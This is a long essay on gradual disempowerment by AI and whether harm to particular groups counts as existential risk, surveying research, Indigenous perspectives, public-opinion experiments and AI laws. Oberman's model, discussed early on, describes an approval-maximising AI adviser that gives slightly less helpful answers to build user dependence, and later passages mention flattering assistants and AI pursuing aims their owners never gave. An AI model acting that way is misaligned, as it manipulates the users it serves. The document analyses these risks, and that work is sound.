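Sahoo (2026), in *Policy Myopia as a Mechanism of Gradual Disempowerment in Post-AGI Governance*, blames gradual disempowerment on short-sighted government. AI systems that compete for attention would amplify whatever is dramatic, and institutions would spend their money on visible crises. An economist hired to forecast slow risks, for example, would keep getting pulled into emergencies and eventually leave. Over time, an institution would have too few skilled people to question AI recommendations and would be unwilling to pay to rebuild that skill. Meanwhile, the AI systems would keep applying values their designers had built in decades earlier.

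In Sahoo's simulations, human capacity declines beyond recovery within 15 to 20 years. Safeguards such as a public register for contesting decisions delay this to between 25 and 35 years but do not prevent it. Sahoo therefore recommends deliberately inefficient measures, including protected budgets for long-term planning and a rule that people must deliberate over the most important decisions themselves. The timelines deserve little weight, because they come from equations that assume the feedback Sahoo wants to demonstrate, and no real institution has followed this path. The mechanism is still plausible for small groups. If benefit claimants quietly gave up appealing, a government that responds mainly to dramatic events would be slow to notice.

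Oberman (2026), in *Individual Disempowerment through an Advice Channel*, considers an AI that can only give advice. It seems safe, because people can always ignore it. Oberman's point is that people who find advice useful gradually stop checking it. A driver who starts by asking for directions may, a year later, be unable to find the way alone. In the model, ε is the share of a person's behaviour that follows the advice, and it changes with each exchange:

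ε<sub>*t*+1</sub> = (1 − δ)ε<sub>*t*</sub> + η(1 − ε<sub>*t*</sub>)

Here η measures how strongly a message builds reliance, and δ measures how quickly reliance fades. If every message builds reliance equally, ε settles at η/(η + δ). For example, if η is 0.05 and δ is 0.01, the person eventually follows the advice five times out of six.

Oberman then supposes that the AI earns a reward for each answer the user approves of, and that users who rely on it more also approve more. An AI that maximises this reward will sometimes give slightly less helpful answers that build dependence, because the extra approval later outweighs the initial loss. In Oberman's numerical example, this increases the total reward only if the AI's memory lasts at least 16 exchanges before it is wiped. If the memory is never wiped, the formulas imply that the AI would keep building dependence for about 64 exchanges, until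 the user followed it nearly half the time.

A safety check before release would miss this, because each message looks harmless and reliance grows only afterwards. Wiping the memory often enough removes the incentive, and a firm cap on reliance limits how much control a person can lose from then on, but neither undoes what the AI has already steered the person into.

The model covers one person and one adviser. It leaves out the loss of skill through disuse and people who use advice to form their own plans. Oberman also acknowledges that somebody has to enforce a cap on reliance, and that the enforcers will be using AI too. This brings the question back to whole institutions, where Kulveit and colleagues began.

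### Would everyone lose, or nearly everyone?

The weakest step is the last, from a very wide loss of influence to a loss by humanity as a whole. Davidson argues that wages may disappear, but somebody will still own the machines. If AI systems earn no wages, all income goes to human owners. If they do earn wages, competition could drive those wages down to the cost of running the systems, because companies can quickly build more computers, and governments could tax the rest. People with that much money would also decide which culture to fund. Davidson concludes that power would become concentrated among a few people rather than pass out of human control.

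The same problem arises at the top of the state. A few dozen people lead the United States, China and the main AI companies. If researchers had solved alignment, these leaders would have truthful AI advisers to warn them that they were about to lose control, and there would be few enough leaders to strike a deal. Davidson guesses that the disempowerment of all humans by well-aligned AI is about ten times less likely than either extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe from misaligned AI.

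Duvenaud replies that owning everything has failed to protect people before. English aristocrats held the land and the political connections before the Industrial Revolution, yet most of the new wealth went to others. Kings once had absolute power and became figureheads. Both cases show that formal ownership can outlast real control. But in both cases, other people took what the old rulers lost, and the kings lost it in open conflict. Parliament's supporters executed Charles I in 1649, and James II fled abroad in 1688. An AI that does what its owner asks has no ambitions of its own, so it is not obvious who would take power from the owner.

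A defender could answer that AI systems may serve a company or ministry as an institution rather than the person who runs it. A chief executive who wanted to slow down would then meet resistance from systems built to protect the company's growth. That is possible, but a chief executive who foresaw this could have the systems changed, unless competition made the change too costly.

Davidson also tried to build the best case for the other side, and found it more convincing than he expected. In his scenario, about 20 leading AI companies compete, and people come to prefer assistants that flatter them and play down long-term dangers. People also begin to accept AI systems pursuing their own projects. Careful investors keep some control, but they are a shrinking minority. Everyone does lose in this scenario, but they lose because the AI systems have aims that their owners never gave them. That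 makes it much closer to Christiano's failure of alignment than to a world where every AI does as it is told.

Duvenaud puts the chance of "doom" by 2100 at 70–80%, and by doom he means the destruction of almost everything he values. He thinks the most likely course is that people lose some influence gradually and then fail at alignment or face a faster takeover, so the figure is not an estimate of gradual disempowerment. He said his estimate would fall to 5% or 10% if he thought a future of freely competing AI beings was good in itself. 80,000 Hours lists, among its reasons for doubt, that disempowerment might not be a catastrophe, since people could flourish in a society that benevolent AI systems ran for them. It says it is very uncertain how likely any of these scenarios is.

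### What the argument implies for groups

Davidson's objection implies a bad outcome for most social groups. If a few thousand owners and officials kept their power, humanity would keep some influence, but clerks, drivers and benefit claimants would lose all of theirs. The argument that losing influence is itself the catastrophe is therefore more convincing for large social groups than for humanity as a whole, its original subject.

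The view does not apply equally to every group. Kulveit and colleagues set aside whether present institutions are just, and their claim that those institutions serve people fairly well is about people on average. 80,000 Hours defends the claim by pointing to rising population, wealth and lifespans, while admitting that societies also wage wars and pollute. An average can hide groups that the same institutions have always treated badly. A payroll clerk had implicit influence because firms needed her, and AI can take it away. A man who has been out of work for 15 years had almost none. AI could disempower him only by weakening his explicit influence, for instance by making a benefit decision too hard to contest.

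*The Invisibility Hypothesis* (2026) applies similar reasoning to poorer countries. In one of its scenarios, rich economies bypass large parts of the Global South rather than exploiting them. Street traders and small workshops carry on, increasingly cut off from AI-run credit, insurance and logistics, and the people who depend on these businesses gradually cease to matter to anyone with power. Groups elsewhere would remain as influential as before, so a single score for humanity's influence could miss this loss. *How Could AI Eliminate Humanity?* uses such a score, from 0 to 1, and states that it leaves open how influence is distributed among people.

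The case that the loss would be permanent is also weaker for one group than for humanity. If all humans lost their influence, nobody would be left to restore it. When one group loses its influence, other people still have votes, money and access to courts, and some of them may take the group's side. But these other people may also be the ones who gained from its loss.

Kulveit and colleagues make one comparison with a particular group, likening relative disempowerment to the position of Indigenous peoples in North America, who may have a flourishing culture of their own but little influence on the society around them. The comparison shows that relative disempowerment can last for generations and that a people can survive it.

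The history of Indigenous peoples is mixed evidence for the rest of the argument. Colonists and their governments took land by war, forced removal and broken treaties, while disease killed a great many people. Indigenous peoples therefore lost their influence largely through force and disease rather than through slow competition in which everyone followed the rules. The absolute losses came first, the reverse of the order Duvenaud expects. The history does fit the argument in that Indigenous nations could bargain from a stronger position while fur traders and colonial armies needed them as hunters and allies. Settlers who wanted farmland needed them much less.

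The comparison also raises a difficulty that Kulveit and colleagues do not address. If a comfortable but powerless existence would be an existential catastrophe for humanity, then peoples who lost control of their own future have already suffered something very similar. Anyone who calls only humanity's loss existential has to explain why the number of people affected makes the difference.

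## The view that harm to one group can be existential for that group

Suppose a people of 4,000 live in one valley of a much larger country. Their schools, clinics and government offices adopt AI services that work only in the national language, and within two generations the children stop learning their own. The land office automates its checks and accepts only written deeds, but these families hold their land by custom, so they lose it. Without a registered address they cannot prove their citizenship, so they also lose the vote. They never regain their language, their land or the vote. Their descendants live scattered across distant cities, while the world's population and wealth keep growing.

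On Bostrom's scale, this harm is crushing but local, so it is not existential. Yet his definition of existential risk fits the valley well if "humanity" is replaced with "a people". An early version, which Cremer and Kemp (2024) quote in *Democratising Risk*, includes outcomes that would "permanently and drastically curtail" the potential of intelligent life from Earth. The people of the valley have permanently lost nearly all their potential as a people.

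Three separate claims could justify calling their loss existential: that a group can cease to exist while its members live on, that slow harm built into institutions kills people, and that those who define existential risk leave out the people who bear it. Each claim leads to a different conclusion about the valley.

### When a people ends

Several Indigenous writers describe the end of their people's world as something that has already happened. In *Indigenous science (fiction) for the Anthropocene*, the Potawatomi scholar Kyle Whyte objects to accounts of climate change that place the catastrophe in the future. Whyte (2019) recounts in *Climate change an unprecedentedly old catastrophe* that in the nineteenth century the United States forced some Potawatomi to move about 1,000 miles, from the Great Lakes to the Great Plains. They had to adapt quickly to a different ecosystem and climate,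 and lost direct contact with the plants and animals of their homeland.

Whyte writes that for many Indigenous peoples, losing access to an important species is comparable to that species going extinct. Whyte also draws on research by Audra Mitchell, who found that global discussion of extinction focuses so heavily on species that it leaves out such losses.

Whyte thinks that the ancestors of today's Anishinaabe peoples, who include the Potawatomi, would see the present as a dystopia. They would find their descendants poorer and less healthy than their neighbours, with little political representation, in a country where most citizens have never heard of them. Whyte calls this "dramatically curtailed collective agency", which is close to Bostrom's wording, although Whyte is writing about colonialism rather than AI, and about particular peoples rather than humanity.

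But these peoples are still here. Whyte quotes Larry Gross, who writes that Native Americans saw their worlds end and "survived the apocalypse". Grace Dillon, quoted in Literary Hub's *Writing Toward a Definition of Indigenous Futurism*, describes a "post–Native Apocalypse world" in which people recover ancestral traditions. An opponent could say that a catastrophe people recover from is not existential, but this recovery is partial. The evidence is also skewed, because a people that ended completely left nobody to write about it. The valley's case is worse than the Potawatomi's because its people lose what they would need to continue.

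The number of future lives at stake is one reason to care whether humanity survives, but by that measure alone the loss of a small people would not be existential, because they account for a tiny share of those lives. Cremer and Kemp mention another reason, obligations between generations, which apply to a people at least as strongly. Whyte describes Indigenous people asking how to return the gifts of their ancestors and how to become good ancestors themselves. A descendant of the valley's people could have a long, comfortable life and still be unable to do either, because much of what the ancestors handed down existed only in that language and on that land, and nobody elsewhere can carry it on. This is probably the best reason to call the loss existential, and it applies even if nobody dies.

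The same reasoning limits the claim to certain groups. Telegraph operators have disappeared as an occupation, and nobody thinks they suffered an existential catastrophe. A hereditary nobility can permanently lose its privileges, to everyone else's benefit. The claim is most plausible for what Young calls a social group, whose members share a way of life, and then only if that way of life cannot continue without the group. It does not cover the benefit claimants over 35 whom a fraud model flags too often. It hardly covers payroll clerks either, because they could lose all their bargaining power and still keep their language, families and towns.

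AI's role in ending a people is also uncertain. Angela Oduor Lungati runs Ushahidi, whose software gathers reports from communities in crisis. In the Institute for Ethics in AI's *Connecting global conversations on ethical AI* (2026), she said that existing AI systems leave out some of the languages her organisation works with. That makes it believable that the valley would lose its language. But governments have suppressed languages without AI, and a model that did learn the valley's language might help to preserve it. Ushahidi hopes to build models from the reports it has collected over 17 years.

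By this view, the valley's people have come to an end, even if every descendant lives to ninety. Calling that end existential does not by itself justify giving its prevention the priority Bostrom gives to existential risks, because he bases that priority on the size of humanity's future.

### Slow harm that kills

Joy Buolamwini, a computer scientist who founded the Algorithmic Justice League, uses the language of existential risk to describe harm to individuals. In *We need to focus on the AI harms that already exist*, an excerpt from her book *Unmasking AI*, Buolamwini (2023) opposes putting AI in weapons because it could kill people, not because she expects a superintelligent system to threaten humanity. When IEEE Spectrum (2024) asked her about that threat, she said the "x-risk" she worries about is the risk of "being excoded", which means being harmed by AI systems.

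AIPressRoom's reprint of the excerpt includes Buolamwini's examples of a hospital triage system that leaves a patient without care, an algorithm that rules someone out for an organ transplant, and software that rejects loan applicants, job applicants or prospective tenants. In the interview *‘Unmasking AI’ and the Fight for Algorithmic Justice* (Syed, 2023), Buolamwini also named people whom police had wrongly arrested after facial recognition misidentified them. One was Porcha Woodruff, who was eight months pregnant and had contractions in a Detroit holding cell.

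Buolamwini writes that "AI systems can kill us slowly" and connects these cases through structural violence, the sociologist Johan Galtung's term for harm that institutions cause by preventing people from meeting basic needs. A woman may die early without anyone attacking her if one system sends her to housing in a polluted area, another denies her insurance and a third gives her low priority at the hospital.

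It is credible that algorithmic decisions could shorten lives. *Whose Safety?* (Silva, 2026) cites research on a deployed health algorithm that referred too few Black patients for care. Buolamwini's examples show how such decisions could shorten a life, but they don't establish how often this has happened. To estimate that, researchers would have to separate the algorithm's effect from that of the unequal health system around it.

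Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025), in *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, object that Buolamwini moves between lethal weapons, individual deaths and structural violence without clearly distinguishing them. They find similar confusion on the other side of the debate. For example, the AI researcher Yoshua Bengio seems to use "catastrophic risk", "extreme risk" and "existential threat" as synonyms. They propose reserving "existential risk" primarily for the risk of human extinction.

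The best reply is that Buolamwini moves between these harms deliberately. She writes that treating physical violence as the ultimate harm is tempting but hides the damage institutions do. Galtung's concept links the harms on her list. A person shot by a drone and a person denied a transplant by an algorithm both die, so whether a death matters should not depend on how quickly it happened or whether there was an attacker.

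That answers the charge of confusion about killing, but "excoded" covers much more than killing. Buolamwini applies it to the actor Tom Hanks, whose digital double appeared in an advertisement without his consent, and to people in endangered professions. She says anyone can be excoded. A category that includes both Hanks and Woodruff helps show how widely AI does harm, but it cannot distinguish the harms that threaten anybody's existence. Buolamwini would need a narrower category for that, perhaps people whose chances of survival fall because many automated decisions go against them.

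Swoboda and colleagues propose counting only extinction as an existential catastrophe. A drawback is that this would exclude the comfortable but powerless future that Kulveit and colleagues describe, even if it happened to all of humanity.

In the valley, the claim about slow killing depends on whether AI causes deaths, which the story leaves open. If the clinic's AI misunderstands patients and some of them die, their deaths matter as much as any others, and their families are owed treatment that works and redress, which Buolamwini finds missing from most discussion of AI governance. If the descendants live longer in the cities than their grandparents did at home, the claim does not apply. Conversely, a group can lose members every year to bad housing and poor medical care while its language, institutions and political influence survive. Slow killing is therefore a grave wrong to the people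 who die, but it threatens the group's existence only when enough people die to end the group.

### Who decides what counts as existential

In March 2023 the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with existential risk, published a letter calling for a pause of at least six months in training the most powerful AI systems. Gebru, Bender and colleagues replied that the letter ignored the harm existing systems were doing (*Statement from the listed authors of Stochastic Parrots*, 2023). They blamed longtermism, the view that the far future should weigh heavily in present decisions, and called it a dangerous ideology. They wanted the people most affected by AI to have a say, including immigrants who face automated border controls, gig workers, and workers traumatised by filtering AI output. Margaret Mitchell, one of the statement's four authors, told Reuters that ignoring active harms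 "is a privilege that some of us don't have" (*AI experts disown Musk-backed campaign citing their research*).

Part of this is an argument about distraction, which concerns priorities rather than the meaning of "existential". The argument about exclusion is more fundamental. Meredith Whittaker, president of the messaging service Signal, made it most sharply in an interview that Belshaw quotes in *Meredith Whittaker on AI doomerism*. She said that arguments about existential risk implicitly ask everyone to wait until the most privileged people are threatened before treating a risk as big enough to care about.

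Defenders of the usual definition can answer that extinction would kill the marginalised too. Silva reports that Max Tegmark, a co-founder of the Future of Life Institute, said in 2023 that other issues "cease to even matter" once everyone is extinct. That is true, and it gives the valley's descendants a stake in preventing extinction, but it is not a reason to leave the loss they have already suffered out of the definition.

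Gebru also criticizes the origins of these ideas. According to a summary by DAIR, her research institute, her paper with Émile Torres traces much of the motivation for building artificial general intelligence (AI that matches people across most tasks) to the twentieth-century eugenics movement. This history could help explain whose interests the field overlooked. But it can't be used to determine whether extinction is likely or whether a definition of existential risk is good, since people with bad motives can be right about a danger.

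Cremer and Kemp make the most careful version of the exclusion argument. They argue that nobody can define the loss of humanity's "potential" without first deciding which futures are worth having, and that the people who made this decision are unusual. Influential definitions grew out of a belief that the future could hold enormous numbers of happy, technologically enhanced beings. Under Bostrom's fuller account, a fair and sustainable society that lasted a billion years without major technological progress would be an existential catastrophe. Most people would probably find it odd to class that future with nuclear extinction, and odder still to do so while excluding the end of the valley's people.

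Cremer and Kemp concede that an unrepresentative view may still be correct, but they argue that relying on one such view is risky when moral questions are so uncertain. Ord has suggested that humanity first make itself safe and then reflect at length on what its potential is. Cremer and Kemp reply that people must already have some idea of that potential to know what threatens it.

Cremer and Kemp's solution doesn't obviously help the valley, though. They would separate the study of extinction and global catastrophe, which can be fairly scientific, from the ethical debate about what kinds of society are good. The loss of a people's language and land would be part of the ethical debate. They therefore support giving more people a voice in that debate, but they don't say that harm to one group is existential.

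Silva and Serena Oduro looked for signs of exclusion in published research. They analysed 69,290 papers accepted between 2020 and 2025 by ten leading conferences on machine learning, language technology and AI ethics. They used a language model to identify likely safety and ethics papers from titles and abstracts, and a second pass recorded the harms, methods and communities each paper mentioned. Safety papers, which covered problems such as misalignment, misuse, loss of control and catastrophic risk, rose from 0.5% to 6.4% of accepted papers and overtook ethics papers in 2025.

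| What the abstracts contained | Safety (2,182 papers) | Ethics (4,226 papers) |
|---|---|---|
| Any harm to people or social groups | 11.3% | 77.8% |
| Black or African-diaspora communities by name | None | 77 papers (1.8%) |
| Data from human participants | 1.1% | 9.8% |
| Automated metrics | 93.8% | 68.5% |

Only eight safety abstracts mentioned race, and 37% of safety abstracts framed no harm of any kind. Just 28 safety papers were mainly about scheming and deception, dangerous capabilities, control or biological risk, which Silva and Oduro group as catastrophic risk.

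Counting abstracts shows what researchers choose to put forward, but not what the rest of a paper discusses, why they chose the subject or whom their work will protect. The conference sample also leaves out journals, workshops and company reports. The count of zero is partly a result of the sorting rules, which classed most work on social bias in language models as ethics. A paper about how a chatbot treats Black users, for example, would usually not have been counted as safety. Silva and Oduro acknowledge this and offer three measures that they consider independent of the sorting. But one of these, how often safety papers mention race, depends on which papers they classed as safety.

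The figure of 28 is also a reason for caution. Many researchers who study the inner workings of models hope to prevent a catastrophe but don't mention one in their abstracts, so leaving Black communities out of an abstract doesn't prove indifference to them either.

The wording of the 254 papers that focus on race is better evidence, because the model recorded it separately from the sorting. Only three described racial harm as a safety issue. Others found that measures meant to make models safer, such as filters for toxic language, harmed speakers of African American English, but presented this as an ethics problem. The classification affects company policy. AI developers' safety frameworks specify dangers that oblige a company to act, and most do not include discrimination among them, although Nvidia's and Cohere's do.

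If the claim about exclusion is right, the valley's people should have had a say in what counts as a catastrophe and in how the land office used its software. The claim leaves open what they would have said, and they might not have wanted the word "existential" at all. Giving them one vote each would not have been enough, since 4,000 people would lose any national or global vote.

They would have a better chance where the decision is local. Buolamwini told the Institute for Ethics in AI about tenants in Brooklyn who organised against a plan to control entry to their building with facial recognition, and used her research to explain the technology to older neighbours. The equivalent for the valley would be a right to refuse the automated land office before it rejected their claims.

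## The view that slow erosion is grave but not existential

Someone could think that what happened to the valley's people was a grave and permanent wrong that the law should have prevented, yet not call it existential because they reserve that word for threats to humanity as a whole. On this view, calling a group's loss existential doesn't make the loss any worse, and there were already good reasons to prevent it.

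Swoboda and colleagues would go further and reserve "existential risk" primarily for human extinction. They leave out permanent collapse and inescapable dystopia because current arguments about AI are mostly about extinction.

But current usage is a weak basis for a definition. If a term covers only what most people already discuss, a danger that few people have studied can't qualify, however bad it is. Kasirzadeh argues that slow processes can be existential in the broader sense, as do Kulveit and colleagues. Adopting the proposal would mean rejecting much of what they say without answering it.

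A better reason to exclude harm to groups is that Bostrom's case for prioritizing existential risk doesn't apply to it, because humanity still has its future when payroll clerks lose their bargaining power. But this reasoning doesn't exclude a permanent dystopia for everyone, which could waste as much of the future as extinction would. A person can therefore reject the extinction-only definition and still deny that slow harm to one group is existential.

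Another possible reason for this view is that slow change gives people time to respond. Swoboda and colleagues examine a similar argument about superintelligent AI, which holds that humanity would pass several checkpoints, such as a fully automated economy, before it was in danger and could stop at any of them. A checkpoint is only useful if people notice when they reach it and can agree to stop. That may seem likely if automating the economy is a single decision, but in the account by Kulveit and colleagues, firms replace workers one at a time because their rivals are doing it, and nobody votes on the result.

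### Hinton's contrast

Hinton called Gebru's concerns less "existentially serious" than his own when a presenter on CNN (2023) asked whether he wished he had given more support to whistleblowers such as her. His answer was brief, and he did not define "existential".

Hinton thought it would be very hard to stop governments from using AI to fight wars with robots. But because every country would lose if AI took over, he thought the United States and China might be able to agree on preventing that, as they might with nuclear war.

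Dangers that everyone shares give everyone the motive to cooperate that Hinton described, which is a practical reason to keep a separate term for them. Harm to a group usually benefits somebody. A police force that scans protesters gains information, and a firm that replaces its payroll clerks saves their wages, so neither has that motive. This difference also suggests that a threatened group needs more outside help, because powerful people will not protect it merely by protecting themselves.

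Some of Gebru's allies were angry with Hinton. Margaret Mitchell, a former leader of Google's AI ethics team, was upset that he had not spoken out during a decade in a powerful position there, especially after Google ousted Gebru in 2020, according to Fortune (2023). Whittaker told Fast Company that it was "disappointing" to see Hinton on a "redemption tour" after others had taken the real risks. His past silence has no bearing on how dangerous a takeover would be, but Whittaker also considered his warnings a distraction from more pressing threats, an objection that does not depend on his conduct.

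### Distraction and dilution

Critics fear that talk of existential risk takes attention away from people whom AI already harms. One response is to widen the term to include those harms, so that they are also treated as urgent. Others fear that a wider term would soon mean no more than "very bad". If a ministry listed forty existential risks, from engineered pandemics to the decline of payroll work, officials would need a new word for the few that could end humanity.

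The first worry reached a large audience in 2023 through an editorial in the journal *Nature*. The editorial, which *Big bang, low bar* quotes and disputes, told readers to stop talking about "tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today". Swoboda and colleagues reconstruct the argument behind such statements roughly as follows:

1. Talk of existential risk from AI has four effects. It increases hype and investment, helps technology executives dominate policy debates while they argue for self-regulation, lets AI companies turn public discussion towards the future, and leads politicians to concentrate on AI that doesn't exist yet.
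2. If it has these effects, it distracts from the harm that AI does today.
3. Therefore, talk of existential risk distracts from the harm that AI does today.

They find little support for either premise. Investment in generative AI grew nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, but they think the release of ChatGPT is a simpler explanation, since it increased both investment and fear. Executives have long dominated policy debates in other industries, such as tobacco and energy, usually by playing down risks. AI companies also respond to present embarrassments, as Google did when it withdrew an image generator that produced biased and historically inaccurate pictures. California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed laws against deepfakes in 2024 and vetoed a bill on catastrophic risk.

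Against the second premise, they argue that attention isn't a fixed quantity. Concern about existential risk could lead people to examine many other dangers along the way, and they cite evidence that interest in AI ethics held steady or grew while talk of extinction increased. But they accept that some trade-offs are real. For example, a developer might spend money removing racist material from its training data to reduce present harm, and someone worried about extinction might consider that a waste.

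Risto Uuk, who co-wrote the paper, works at the Future of Life Institute, a participant in this dispute. The paper's political evidence is also dated. Newsom signed a law on catastrophic risk, SB 53, a year after the veto, and President Biden's executive order on AI, which the paper cites because it dealt with bias and job losses, is no longer in force. Even so, laws on catastrophic risk remain the exception in the United States. Most state AI laws and proposals focus on matters such as bias and discrimination, according to the law firm Fisher Phillips in *New York Governor Signs Sweeping AI Safety Law*.

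Congress could soon provide a clearer test. *Senate AI bill would let Washington block unsafe models* (Stan, September 2026) describes a draft that would impose a duty of care on AI companies, let the government block unsafe models, and override state AI laws. If those included the laws on bias, Congress would be trading protection from present harm for protection from dangerous models, which is very close to what critics fear.

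Deregulation also threatens those state laws, alongside concern about extinction. An executive order of December 2025 directed federal agencies to challenge state laws that stand in the way of a "minimally burdensome national standard", according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* says the federal government opposes state safety laws too, because it fears overregulation. Deregulation may therefore be a bigger threat than talk of extinction to people whom AI already harms. Smith (2026), in *What the Blue Wave Means for AI Policy*, expects the patchwork of American rules to survive the midterm elections, although a federal standard could follow.

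Shifting attention back to the present wouldn't necessarily help disempowered groups either. The House of Lords, Britain's upper chamber, said that fears about human existence were exaggerated and must not distract policymakers. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* reports that its near-term security concerns were cyberattacks, child abuse material, terrorist content and disinformation, none of which is a group's loss of influence. The paper argues that neither side of the debate deals adequately with harm in the Global South.

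### Testing the distraction argument

Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested whether alarming news makes people care less about present problems. They ran three online experiments in 2024 with 10,800 participants in total. The first had 3,000 Americans, the second had 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons, and the third had 4,800 Americans. All samples were balanced for gender and political ideology.

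Each of three treatment groups read five headlines with short introductions, about existential risks, immediate risks or the benefits of AI. A control group read none. Hoes and Gilardi used ChatGPT to rewrite real headlines in the style of the *New York Times*, so that differences in writing would not affect the results. Participants then rated whether AI could cause various outcomes, how likely these were within ten years and how significant they would be.

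The table shows the effects of reading the existential-risk headlines. An asterisk marks results that were still statistically significant after a correction for testing many hypotheses at once.

| What participants rated | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI's capability to cause existential harm (1–5) | +0.28* | | +0.25* |
| AI's capability to cause immediate harm (1–5) | +0.18* | | +0.12 |
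| Impact of immediate harm (1–10) | | −0.42 | +0.11 |
| Likelihood of immediate harm (1–10) | | +0.36 | +0.07 |

The headlines made people somewhat more worried about existential harm and, in Study 1, about immediate harm as well. The fall of 0.42 in Study 2 is the only result in the table that favours the distraction argument. It narrowly missed significance after the correction, with an adjusted *p*-value of 0.051, and did not recur in the larger Study 3, though that study was not an exact repeat because it included no Britons. In Study 3, participants in every group thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and more likely to do so.

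Hoes and Gilardi report no consistent evidence of distraction, a more cautious claim than their title. Their participants rated each danger separately, shortly after reading a few headlines, and never had to prioritize one danger over another, as a legislature with time for one AI bill or a foundation with a fixed budget must. The experiments are good evidence that the public can worry about two dangers at once, but the critics were mostly worried about distraction among lawmakers and research funders.

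Message testing also weakens the case for widening the label "existential" to attract attention. Trippenbach, Scala and colleagues (2025), in *From Catastrophic to Concrete*, note that campaigns about existential risk have not produced sustained public action. They tested messages on 1,063 people and found that concern rises when the subject is closer to home, such as jobs, relationships or mental health. Campaigners for displaced clerks would probably do better to talk about lost jobs than about existential catastrophe.

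### What the law counts as catastrophic

In legislation, a label can decide what a company has to do. SB 53 has been in force since January 2026. It makes large developers of the most powerful models publish a safety framework, assess catastrophic risks and report critical safety incidents, normally within 15 days. The text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025) defines a catastrophic risk by three main conditions:

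- **Size.** The model would materially contribute to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage to property or loss of it.
- **Timing.** The harm would arise from a single incident.
- **Conduct.** The model would give expert-level help with a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, evade its developer's or user's control, or act without meaningful human oversight in a cyberattack or a crime such as murder or theft.

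Injury to 51 people could meet California's threshold for a catastrophe, whereas Grey and Segerie use the word for events that affect roughly a tenth of the world's population. But California's law limits the kinds of harm that count, so a million people could lose their bargaining power over ten years without meeting its definition. The law also excludes federal government activity that is lawful, such as legally authorized surveillance or benefit decisions.

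The attack on the power grids in Kasirzadeh's MISTER scenario would be a catastrophic event under the law if a frontier model carried it out without meaningful human oversight, but the years of surveillance, disinformation and unemployment before it would not. The law therefore addresses something like the trigger, but not the slow damage that, in the scenario, makes the trigger so dangerous.

This division was deliberate. Goodwin's *California Moves to Regulate Frontier AI With a Focus on Catastrophic Risk* (2025) contrasts the law's subject with "more immediate risks such as bias, misinformation, or privacy concerns". The division may also last, because the law doesn't ask California's Department of Technology to review the definition of catastrophic risk. From January 2027, the department must recommend each year only whether to update the definitions of a frontier model and its developers.

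New York's RAISE Act is similar. *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026) reports that Governor Kathy Hochul signed the final version in March 2026, that it aligns some key definitions with California's, and that it takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois has also enacted a frontier-AI law, according to AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026). CSIS sees a consensus forming around published safety frameworks. This makes the choice of label more important, because companies that write a framework to satisfy these laws have no legal reason to cover a danger the laws omit.

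The White House accord of September 2026 is voluntary. Reuters reported in December that six companies had agreed to set up internal safety teams and hire outside auditors by the end of the year. Neither the teams nor the auditors would detect a group's loss of influence unless somebody asked the auditors to look for it.

The European Union's AI Act comes closer, because it classifies many systems by what people use them for. *An Overview of the Risk-based Model of AI Governance* (Fry, 2025) lists the uses the Act prohibits, which include social scoring and predicting crime from profiling alone. The Act also restricts systems that infer a person's race, political opinions or trade union membership from biometric data. A lower tier covers high-risk uses in areas such as employment, essential services, policing, migration and the courts. Developers of high-risk systems must identify risks to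 health, safety and fundamental rights, and the systems must pass an assessment before going on the market.

The payroll clerk would have more protection if she lived in Lyon instead of London:

| What happens to her | How the EU AI Act treats it |
|---|---|
| A model flags her benefit claim | Probably high-risk, because benefits are an essential public service |
| Police scan her face live on the way to a march | Prohibited, with exceptions such as finding missing people, preventing a terrorist attack and identifying suspects in serious crimes |
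| AI takes over payroll work | Not covered, because the employment rules apply to AI that helps to hire or manage people |
| Her influence declines because of all three | No category |

The prohibitions have applied since February 2025. The high-risk duties were due to apply in August 2026, but the European Commission proposed in November 2025 to postpone them.

The last row of the table matters most for slow disempowerment. Each assessment covers one system, so every system that affects the clerk could pass without anyone examining their combined effect. Vredenburgh found the same problem with the precautionary principle. Fry adds that for some AI technologies nobody can calculate how likely or how bad the outcome will be, and that official ideas of risk tend to reflect the interests of dominant groups and leave out marginalised ones. Regulators have to decide who is at risk before they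 can measure the risk, and if they think only of individual users, they will not look for harm to a group.

The EU has a broader category for the most capable general-purpose models. It calls a danger from such a model a "systemic risk" if it could spread widely and seriously harm, among other things, fundamental rights or society as a whole. This definition doesn't require deaths or a single incident, so it could include the slow disempowerment of a large group. The voluntary code of practice that accompanies these rules, published in July 2025, has a narrower emphasis. Companies that sign it must always assess four dangers: loss of control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and chemical, biological, radiological and nuclear weapons. They must also look for other systemic risks, but they have considerable discretion over which ones they identify. A small fraud model in a benefits office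 would be outside the category because it is not a general-purpose model.

Slow disempowerment falls outside both laws on catastrophic risk, which usually address disasters, and discrimination laws, which usually address unequal treatment. When payroll clerks all lose their bargaining power together, they have not suffered a disaster or been treated unequally.

Adding group disempowerment to SB 53's definition would not solve this. A loss that takes ten years has no date from which to count 15 days, and the developer of a model may not know how hundreds of councils and employers use it. Supporters of the narrow term can fairly say that slow erosion needs different laws, whatever people call it.

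### Two sets of remedies

Kasirzadeh and Kulveit et al. both propose measures against slow harm, though their aim is to protect humanity as a whole. Kasirzadeh's system of separate monitors for each sector could help the clerk if the monitors shared their findings. A benefits regulator might see that a model wrongly flags many older claimants, while a labour agency sees that payroll vacancies have disappeared. Neither would know that both problems were harming the same people unless someone compared the records.

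To find out whether benefit claimants are also the people police scan at protests, an official would need to link benefit, employment and police data, and a government could use the resulting database against the people it was meant to protect. Regular surveys of volunteers would be safer, but they would probably miss some people who had stopped dealing with the state.

Kulveit and colleagues want to measure human influence directly. They suggest tracking how much of the economy's income goes to people rather than AI, and how many major decisions AI makes in companies and governments. These are national totals, so they could stay steady while one group lost all its influence. A measure for benefit claimants would have to be more specific, such as how many people dispute a wrong decision and how many of them win.

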